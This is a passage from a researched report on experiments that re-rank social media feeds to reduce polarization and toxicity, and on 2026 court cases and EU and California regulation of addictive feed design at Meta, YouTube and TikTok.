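| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

The overall fall in polarization could plausibly be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.05 standard deviations. The experiment was too small to show which ranking worked best. It ran for six months, but that includes time before the rankings began, so people had used a changed feed for only roughly three to four months by the final survey in January.

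For part of the polarization measure, people rated their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. The average gap between the two ratings was about 40 degrees, and it fell by 1.5, a change of borderline significance. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.11-degree change that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that earlier experiment measured only warmth towards the other party. In the Challenge, about half of the reduction seems to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own party, so the effect on warmth towards the other party was probably well under 1.5 degrees.

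Participants rated their wellbeing by reporting how often in the past two weeks they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. The result makes it unlikely that wellbeing improved by more than about 0.035 standard deviations on average, a smaller gain than people got from leaving Facebook. Only 53% of the sample completed either of the later surveys, but the rate was similar across groups.

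The extension also put one survey question a week in the feed. Some questions asked whether reading the platform that day had made the person feel angry, sad or disgusted. The rankings had no significant effect on the answers, perhaps because few people responded. Piccardi and colleagues had asked more often and removed hostile posts more thoroughly.

People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse, as measured by whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline, and Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other side may be unpleasant, and notes that the team had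 little chance to test the rankings on users first. The added posts also came from accounts that people had not chosen to follow.

Reordering reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20, but increased time on X by 0.32. Because people spent so little time on each site in the browser, these were changes of about −7%, −11% and +11%. Stray and colleagues call the effects small, but Kuaishou's engineers report gains of half a percent as a success, so a platform would probably not regard a 7% fall as small. Total time across the three sites fell by about 2%, which could be due to chance.

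The increase on X suggests that its usual ranking didn't keep people there as long as it could have. But Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, or about a sixth, and the researchers don't know why the results differed between platforms.

### A less extreme feed on Bluesky

Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned them to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the election. One feed was chronological. Another ranked posts by predicted engagement, choosing the popular posts most like those the user had responded to before.

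The third feed, "diversified extremity", also used predicted engagement, but it lowered political posts that Perspective rated as toxic (rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a discussion) and raised those rated as constructive. It also lowered political posts from anyone who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, a threshold based on the most active 1% of users.

These adjustments can be small. In a pilot, the researchers took the natural logarithm of a post's likes and multiplied it by a number between 0.965 for the most toxic posts and 1.02 for the most constructive. With this formula, a highly constructive post would need about 690 likes to match a highly toxic post with 1,000. The new ranking reduced the toxic share of the top 250 posts from 4.3% to 2.8%, or only about four fewer posts.

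In the main experiment, the engagement-based feed showed people more toxic political posts than the chronological one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that moral outrage and political content increased most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People with the engagement-based feed came to believe that other users disliked the opposing party more. They also became worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts, although the university's accounts differ on whether they overestimated or underestimated it.

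The diversified feed showed people less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) attributes this to limiting the influence of extreme users and says the algorithm did not moderate content. But the published scoring method penalises toxic political posts directly, so part of the reduction came from that penalty.

After the election, people with the diversified feed also enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed. The researchers measured enjoyment with statements such as "I look forward to engaging with content on BlueSky". This is evidence that a less toxic feed can still be enjoyable, but someone can enjoy an app more without being happier in general.

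The engagement-based feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. The study can't show whether people would have visited more or less often, because it required them to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. The results also may not apply to a platform with a more even political mix, because Bluesky's users lean left.

### When hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

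Platforms may have a commercial reason to keep toxic posts. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier field experiment found that hiding these posts reduced engagement and that people moved some of their activity to other social media sites. Hostility may not be the only reason such posts attract attention. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

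Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues then tested whether a similar filter would improve mental health. Their extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if Perspective predicted that at least a third of readers would call them toxic. For half of the treatment group, it also hid posts that treated other people as inferior or less than human. For part of the control group, it hid a matching share of posts at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of hiding toxic posts from that of hiding posts in general.

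The experiment ran in two waves, during the 2024 campaign and in 2025. The main analysis covered 664 people, who answered the PHQ-8 and GAD-7 questionnaires before the filter began and six weeks later. The filter cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75% to 0.05%.

An index combining their depression and anxiety symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control group, with a plausible range of about 0.05 to 0.25. Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale. The share of people above a cut-off for moderate symptoms of either condition rose by 12.1 percentage points. To match a related questionnaire, the researchers used a depression cut-off equivalent to 9 on the PHQ-8. With the usual cut-off of 10, the rise in the share of people above the depression cut-off was only marginally significant.

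Hiding posts at random did not worsen symptoms, so disruption to the feed in general is unlikely to be the cause. Results were similar in both waves. Symptoms were still 0.13 SD higher after twelve weeks, although fewer people answered that survey.

The researchers attribute the effect on symptoms mainly to loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD. A friend's rant about politics shows what the friend cares about, even if it is unpleasant to read. The effect on symptoms was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary personal accounts. It was also larger for people who mainly used Facebook or X than for those who mainly used Reddit, where discussion centres on subjects rather than friends.

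A second possible explanation is that other people's bad behaviour makes readers feel better about themselves. People with the filter rated themselves less favourably compared with others, by 0.19 SD. This result was no longer significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested, so it is much weaker evidence than the loneliness result.

### What the filter might cost

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimated the cost of the extra symptoms at $158 per person. They began with a published formula that converts symptom scores and age into a measure of health-related quality of life, on which 1 represents full health. The average fell by 0.0195. Over six weeks, that is a loss of:

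0.0195 × 6/52 = 0.00225 years of full health

This is about 20 hours. The researchers valued the loss at each person's household income, which produced the $158 figure, with a plausible range of $38 to $243. Standard values of $50,000 to $150,000 for a year of full health would instead give $113 to $338.

The estimate covers only the people whose feeds the extension filtered. It leaves out any benefit to the targets of abuse and any reduction in violence outside the platforms. The researchers say their results are not a reason to abandon moderation.

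The size of the effect is also doubtful. The experiment enrolled 1,394 people instead of the roughly 2,578 planned, and fewer than half of those enrolled entered the main analysis. With that precision, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.14 SD or larger, so if the true effect is smaller, the result probably exaggerates it. It would also be surprising if removing 8% of a desktop feed did more than twice as much harm as leaving Facebook does good.

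The loneliness result needs particular caution because the researchers added those questions after seeing that symptoms had worsened in the first wave, and the main estimate is based on only about 170 people. A broader estimate that included later answers from the first wave was 0.21 SD. The comparisons between Facebook and Reddit users, and between people with more and fewer personal posts, are also less reliable than the main result because the researchers did not randomly assign people to those groups.

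Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is the closest comparison. It found no detectable effect on wellbeing, and its results make a decline of more than about 0.05 SD unlikely. Three researchers worked on both projects. Both results could be right, because that ranking only moved toxic posts down, and the surveys asked about good moods rather than symptoms. But a larger experiment should repeat the filter test before a platform relies on it.

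### Why a less hostile feed may not improve mood

The changes affected only a small part of most people's day. Someone who sees fewer insults during eight minutes on a computer may still see plenty on a phone. This could explain why the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no effect on wellbeing, though it can't explain why symptoms got worse in the filter experiment.

People may also value some hostile posts. In the filter experiment, 48% of the toxic political posts on Facebook favoured the viewer's own side, 11% favoured the other side, and the rest were unclear, so many of the hidden posts were probably attacks by allies. This fits Milli and colleagues' finding that attacks on the other side remained about as common when people's own preferences determined the feed. People can find such attacks reassuring even if the attacks make them dislike opponents more.

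The posts that replace hostile ones also matter. Bluesky's diversified feed still favoured posts similar to ones people had liked, and users enjoyed it more than the engagement-based feed. Add News gave people stories from outlets they had not chosen to follow, and their experience got worse. Each experiment changed several things at once, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Polarization and mood are also different outcomes. A Democrat who feels two degrees warmer towards Republicans has no particular reason to sleep better or feel less anxious. The emotional results from X suggest that hostile posts upset people as they scroll, but the feeling usually passes. Upsetting people less often may be worthwhile in itself, even if it doesn't improve a score that covers two weeks.

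Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, covering toxic posts with a warning that people can click through, or filtering friends' posts less strictly than those of public figures. An experiment could compare both ideas with removing toxic posts completely, and measure loneliness from the start.

### Small effects on a large platform

Nobody would notice a fall of 0.027 standard deviations in a friend's polarization, but it could matter across a platform with 100 million users. If polarization follows a bell curve and 10% of users are above some worrying level, the fall would move about 470,000 of them below it.

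Harms also add up at this scale. If 10% of those users had symptoms above a cut-off, a worsening of 0.15 SD would put about 2.9 million more people above it. A platform that adopted a ranking for its small average benefit would therefore have to take equally small harms seriously, including the 0.038 SD decline in people's experience of the platforms.

Stray and colleagues expect that polarization would fall more if a platform adopted their rankings for everyone. The rankings would then reach phones, less polarized users might share less hostile material, and politicians and publishers would have a reason to write more constructively. These effects are plausible, but the experiment did not measure them. Writers could also learn to imitate the wording that a classifier scores highly without becoming less divisive.

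The researchers also argue that permanently changing a feed could achieve more than a single conversation or advertisement. These brief interventions reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect tends to fade. The Challenge only partly supports this argument, because it found a smaller effect after several months of a changed feed and did not measure effects over years.

It is also uncertain how much a small fall in polarization would affect politics. The Challenge found a slight rise in general trust in other people, but no significant change in support for political violence or in empathy with the other side. Researchers disagree about whether disliking the other party weakens people's support for democracy.

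Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose feeds like these. Feeds supplied by a server can also reach people on their phones, which would remove one of the main limits of the extension experiments. Researchers would still need to assign the feeds at random, and assigning whole groups of friends to the same feed would show whether changes in what people share make the effect larger.

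## Courts and regulators: the Los Angeles verdict, California's law and the EU's TikTok findings

Courts and regulators can make a company change everyone's feed, whereas researchers can change the feeds of a few thousand volunteers. United States law strongly protects online speech, so those seeking a change there usually have to show that the problem lies in how a feed works rather than in what people post. Three actions in 2026 tested that distinction. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their products. A federal judge refused to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reached the preliminary view that TikTok's feed breaks EU law.

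### A lawsuit about design

Kaley, whose surname the court withheld, was 20 when her case came to trial. She said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), she testified that she constantly compared herself with others, used filters to improve her appearance, and ran to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had. She said she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance.

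Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, so claims about harmful posts rarely reach a jury. Kaley's lawyers argued instead that the products were defective and that the companies had failed to warn users of the risks. They named infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters as defects, and compared the apps to a "digital casino".

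Legal scholars disagree about whether design can be separated from content in this way. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska compares the distinction to the difference between what a book contains and how it is printed. He thinks social media companies are closer to printers than to authors, and that even this understates the case. He compares them instead to a slot machine that has a record of a player's favourite games and starts the next round unless the player opts out. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University calls the distinction illusory, because gathering, organising and distributing content is what publishers do. If plaintiffs can avoid Section 230 by suing over design, he says, they will always do so and the law will protect very little.

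The experiments suggest that some design features are easier to separate from content than others. In the Chicago trial, both groups could watch the same Netflix programmes, so the difference in viewing came from autoplay. Researchers could study infinite scroll or notifications in the same way. Ranking is much harder to isolate, because changing it also changes which posts people see. A claim about ranking is therefore partly a claim about content, even if no single post is to blame.

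### The evidence on cause

The jurors had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in Kaley's problems, not whether the apps had created them. Over five weeks they heard from Kaley, therapists, engineers and executives, including Mark Zuckerberg. The companies pointed to medical records that indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and said her therapist had never recorded social media as a cause of her problems. They also argued that nobody had proved scientifically that social media causes mental illness. YouTube added that it is a streaming service rather than a social media platform.

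The experiments on adults can't settle a case like this. The average benefit of leaving Instagram was far too small to account for severe depression, but a small average is compatible with serious harm to a few people, and the trial that measured it included no one under 18. No experiment can show how one woman would have fared without the apps, so the jury had to judge from her history and the testimony.

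Michigan Public reports that Kaley's lawyers also used internal Meta documents. According to one, the company had to attract children as "tweens" if it wanted to "win big with teens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Zuckerberg replied that keeping young users safe had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience.

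These documents are evidence of what Meta wanted and knew, but not evidence that Instagram caused depression, since children also return to things they enjoy. Zuckerberg's answer has a similar weakness, because people do keep using products that give them what they say they don't want. Twitter's users, for example, spent more time with a ranked feed even though they liked its political posts less.

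Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering leader who later consulted for Instagram, told Scientific American that infinite scroll and autoplay never had a meaningful safety review. He recalled that Instagram once showed people a "you're all caught up" message, then added suggested posts at the bottom of the feed so they could keep scrolling. These recommendations removed a stopping point. Béjar also said that fewer than 20 people on the company's wellbeing team worked on teenage suicide and mental health when it had about 30,000 engineers.

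### The award and the appeals

On 25 March the jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. It had found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, both acted with malice, according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026). Meta was liable for 70%, or $4.2 million, and Google for the other $1.8 million. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

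These sums are trivial for both companies, but the trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what similar claims are worth. Scientific American counted roughly 1,600 pending cases in California, and more than 10,000 individual cases and 800 from school districts nationwide. Ten thousand awards of $6 million would total $60 billion, but other plaintiffs may have weaker evidence, and one jury's verdict doesn't bind another.

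In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She reasoned that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, and that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content (The American Bazaar, 2026). She also rejected a free-speech defence under the First Amendment, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026). In her order, which Kaley's lawyers quote in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), she found enough evidence that Instagram's design features were a substantial factor in the harm, and that Meta had never adequately warned young users.

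Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform* (Huamani, 2026). Appeal courts usually defer to juries on facts, so Dickinson expects the appeal to be decided on questions of law. If the court rules that Section 230 or the First Amendment protects the companies' design choices, Kaley could lose even if the jury was right about what made her ill.

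### Meta's settlement with the states

A separate case may change Meta's products sooner. State attorneys general had accused the company of encouraging children to use its products excessively and misleading the public about the risks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that their investigation followed newspaper articles, first in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, which found that Meta knew Instagram could harm the mental health and body image of teenagers, especially girls. Meta has since introduced separate teenage accounts with stronger protections.

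Meta denied the states' allegations, but on 26 August it agreed to settle with 47 of them and end a federal trial in Oakland, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). It will pay between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, depending on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

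If the court approves, users under 18 in the participating states will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. According to the privacy group EPIC, teenagers will also be able to choose a chronological feed and turn off autoplay, and parents will be able to make either one the default.

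Reports conflict on whether the agreement curbs infinite scroll. Fortune (2026) includes it among the curbed features, but Jennifer King, a Stanford researcher quoted by Tech Policy Press, says the agreement doesn't address it, and it isn't on EPIC's list.

CyberInsider reports that most of the terms will last ten years, and that the time limit and night block will last at least five. An independent auditor will check compliance, and a new research foundation will receive data from users who agree to share it. That data would be much more informative if the limits began at a different time in each state, in random order, so that researchers could compare teenagers who had them with teenagers who didn't yet. If the limits begin in every state at once, any change in mood could be due to something else that happened that year.

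The settlement sets no legal precedent and does not cover New Mexico, where Meta is challenging judgments of more than $900 million. A jury there found that the company misled consumers about safety, in a case mainly about child predators rather than the feed.

### California's limits on personalised feeds

Kaley's lawyers sued over harm that had already happened. California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, tries to prevent it by regulating personalisation directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, describes its main provisions:

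- Platforms need verifiable consent from a parent before they give a minor an "addictive feed", meaning one personalised from past behaviour.
- Personalisation is off by default for minors, and the default limit on their feeds is one hour a day.
- By 2027, platforms must assess whether each user is a minor.

Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to suspend key parts of the law while they challenged it. They argued that choosing what goes into a teenager's feed is speech, and relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated platforms' content moderation as protected expression.

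Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August. He accepted that moderation can be expressive, because a decision to ban posts about self-harm is a value judgement. But he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He wrote that a platform recommends cat videos because it predicts that someone will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good.

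The comparison with a mirror is only partly accurate, because engineers choose the weights. When Facebook gave a long comment 30 times the weight of a like, it was not simply reflecting its users' interests. But Davila's main point doesn't depend on the comparison, since predicting that someone will respond to a post is different from endorsing the post.

Many rankings do both, which is a harder problem. YouTube predicts what viewers will like, but it also demotes borderline videos using people's judgements of accuracy and harm, the kind of decision Davila considered expressive. If courts protected any ranking that contained such judgements, companies could add a few to the formula and claim protection for all of it.

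Davila had only to predict who was likely to win the case, and his reasoning did not require the state to prove that personalised feeds harm children. Appeals from his court go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which could distinguish speech from design differently.

### The EU's first finding on TikTok's design

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts duties on very large platforms whether or not anyone has sued them. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks their services create, including those from the design of their recommender systems. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The Commission began investigating TikTok in February 2024 and sent it three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. Two concerned how people use the feed, and the third, in July, concerned the privacy of minors'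 accounts.

The finding of 6 February covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could lead to compulsive use and had ignored useful indicators, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. A Commission spokesman said TikTok was by far the most used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds.

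The Commission also thought TikTok's safeguards were weak, because people could easily dismiss its screen-time reminders and parental controls took time and skill to set up. The Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll "over time", adding effective breaks, including at night, and changing the recommender system. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

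### The second finding, on rabbit holes

The European Commission's preliminary finding of 6 November dealt more directly with how TikTok ranks videos. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission objects that the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Officials said it was the first time an EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

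Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One of these may be harmless, but officials argued that hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable person's mental health, even if the videos never become more extreme. Researchers studying YouTube tested a different claim, that recommendations lead viewers down a "rabbit hole" of steadily more extreme videos.

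The Commission's case therefore separates design from content less completely than Kaley's lawyers tried to. The Commission doesn't object to any individual video, but its case still depends on what the videos are about, since nobody has accused TikTok of harming people by showing them hundreds of cooking videos.

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines TikTok's 2025 risk report, in which the company acknowledges that repeated exposure to what it calls "concentrated content" may harm wellbeing. TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", a set of models meant to avoid showing similar videos on sensitive themes one after another. The company doesn't say in the report how much repetition these models allow.

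The report rates the remaining risk as "medium", partly because of how many videos TikTok has removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that this is the wrong evidence, because dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules. TikTok could remove every prohibited video and still show someone 50 permitted clips about dieting. The report also gives one rating to a category of risks that includes extended use and comparing oneself with others, so readers can't tell how serious TikTok considers repetition on its own.

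The Commission concluded that dispersion doesn't work well enough. It also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "Not interested" stops working after a while. The audit by Kaplan and colleagues partly supports this, since clips sometimes returned when an account went back to watching the subject. The Commission's tests are harder to evaluate because it keeps its methods secret to stop platforms from adapting to them.

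According to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026), the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on people's explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test its algorithm regularly.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok can examine the evidence and reply in writing before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Neither TikTok nor ByteDance publishes its global revenue.

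### What each side has to prove

| | Los Angeles verdict | California ruling | EU findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did negligence substantially contribute to one woman's harm? | Is the free-speech challenge likely to succeed? | Did TikTok properly assess and reduce risks to its users? |
| Who has to make the case | The plaintiff | The companies | The Commission |
| Proof that a particular person was harmed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
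| Stage reached | Under appeal | Temporary block refused | Preliminary |

In an ordinary American civil case, the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. California sets a higher standard for punitive damages, which require "clear and convincing" evidence of malice or similar misconduct. The jury found that Kaley met both standards, but its verdict applies only to her case and doesn't establish that Instagram or YouTube harms many teenagers.

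The Commission's task is easier in one respect, because it can act on a risk before anyone can prove an injury. TikTok could breach the DSA by failing to investigate a danger that later turned out to be small. But the DSA sets no maximum for repeated videos or minutes of scrolling, so the Commission has to show in each case why a company's measures fall short. Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that this puts regulators at a disadvantage. She wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet.

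Dittmer draws on research by the human rights group Amnesty International. In less than an hour, the feed of an account set up as a child's went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts. Such a test can show that a feed exposes children to a risk, which is relevant under the DSA, but it would not have been enough in the Los Angeles case.

The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to choose what they recommend to minors. If the final law requires no more than that, a company might comply by adding a small survey-based term to an otherwise unchanged formula.

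### Which of the changes have experimental support

The evidence is best for changes that interrupt viewing, and weakest for the changes to ranking that the Commission wants most.

| Change | Where it appears | Closest experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay off | Meta settlement, as an option | Adults watched 21 minutes less Netflix a day |
| No infinite scroll | EU, February | A "load more" button on TikTok had no clear effect on sense of agency |
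| Screen-time breaks | EU, February | Half of people stopped within seven seconds of a pop-up, but some who dismissed it scrolled on for over 20 minutes |
| Personalisation off | SB 976; Meta settlement, as an option | Adults on TikTok had less problematic use but no measurable change in mental health |
| Daily limits and night blocks | SB 976 (limit only); Meta settlement | Indirect: adults who left Facebook or Instagram completely felt slightly better |
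| More weight on explicit preferences | EU, November | Small studies found a greater sense of control |
| No use of viewing time | EU, November | No public trial on TikTok |

None of these results shows that a change improves teenagers' mental health. Nearly all the participants were adults, and several of the studies measured only time spent or feelings of control. Purpose Mode, a browser extension from Carnegie Mellon University, removes infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations together. Scientific American reports that its users spent about 21 fewer minutes a day on social media sites and felt less distracted. But the study was small and can't show which of the three changes mattered.

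Breaks at night need particular care. The Chinese platform's sleep reminder increased late-night viewing, perhaps because the reminder was itself a video that the recommender could learn from. Stopping the feed completely would avoid that problem, though people might move to another app.

Removing viewing time would be a much larger change to TikTok's feed. Consider two invented clips, scored with the simplified formula that the *New York Times* reported:

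| | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Points from likes and comments | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Points from expected viewing time | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Score now | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Score without viewing time | 1.2 | 0.4 |

If the second clip is about dieting, someone who watches such clips closely but never likes them would see fewer of them, though someone who likes and comments on them would not get the same protection. The feed would also depend more on the minority of viewers who like or comment, and Facebook found that rewarding comments can promote posts that make people angry.

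Asking viewers what they want to see would avoid some of these difficulties, but a teenager with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more diet videos. Letting viewers state their preferences is valuable because it gives them more control over their feeds, but it can't replace a limit on how often sensitive subjects appear.

Outside researchers can change what viewers see or how they behave, but only TikTok can remove viewing time as a factor in its ranking. The company has already run a related experiment. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which showed that TikTok had made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.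 This doesn't prove that the changes would have saved him. American senators demanded an explanation from the company in August.

A control group of that size is hard to justify. TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, so 10% of its EU users alone would be 17 million people. Several thousand people in each group are enough to detect even a small average change in mood. Rare outcomes require more people, but a trial can study them without withholding protection. TikTok could give everyone its current safeguards, then choose a group at random and either add stricter limits or stop using viewing time to rank their videos. It could end the trial early if either group's symptoms got worse.
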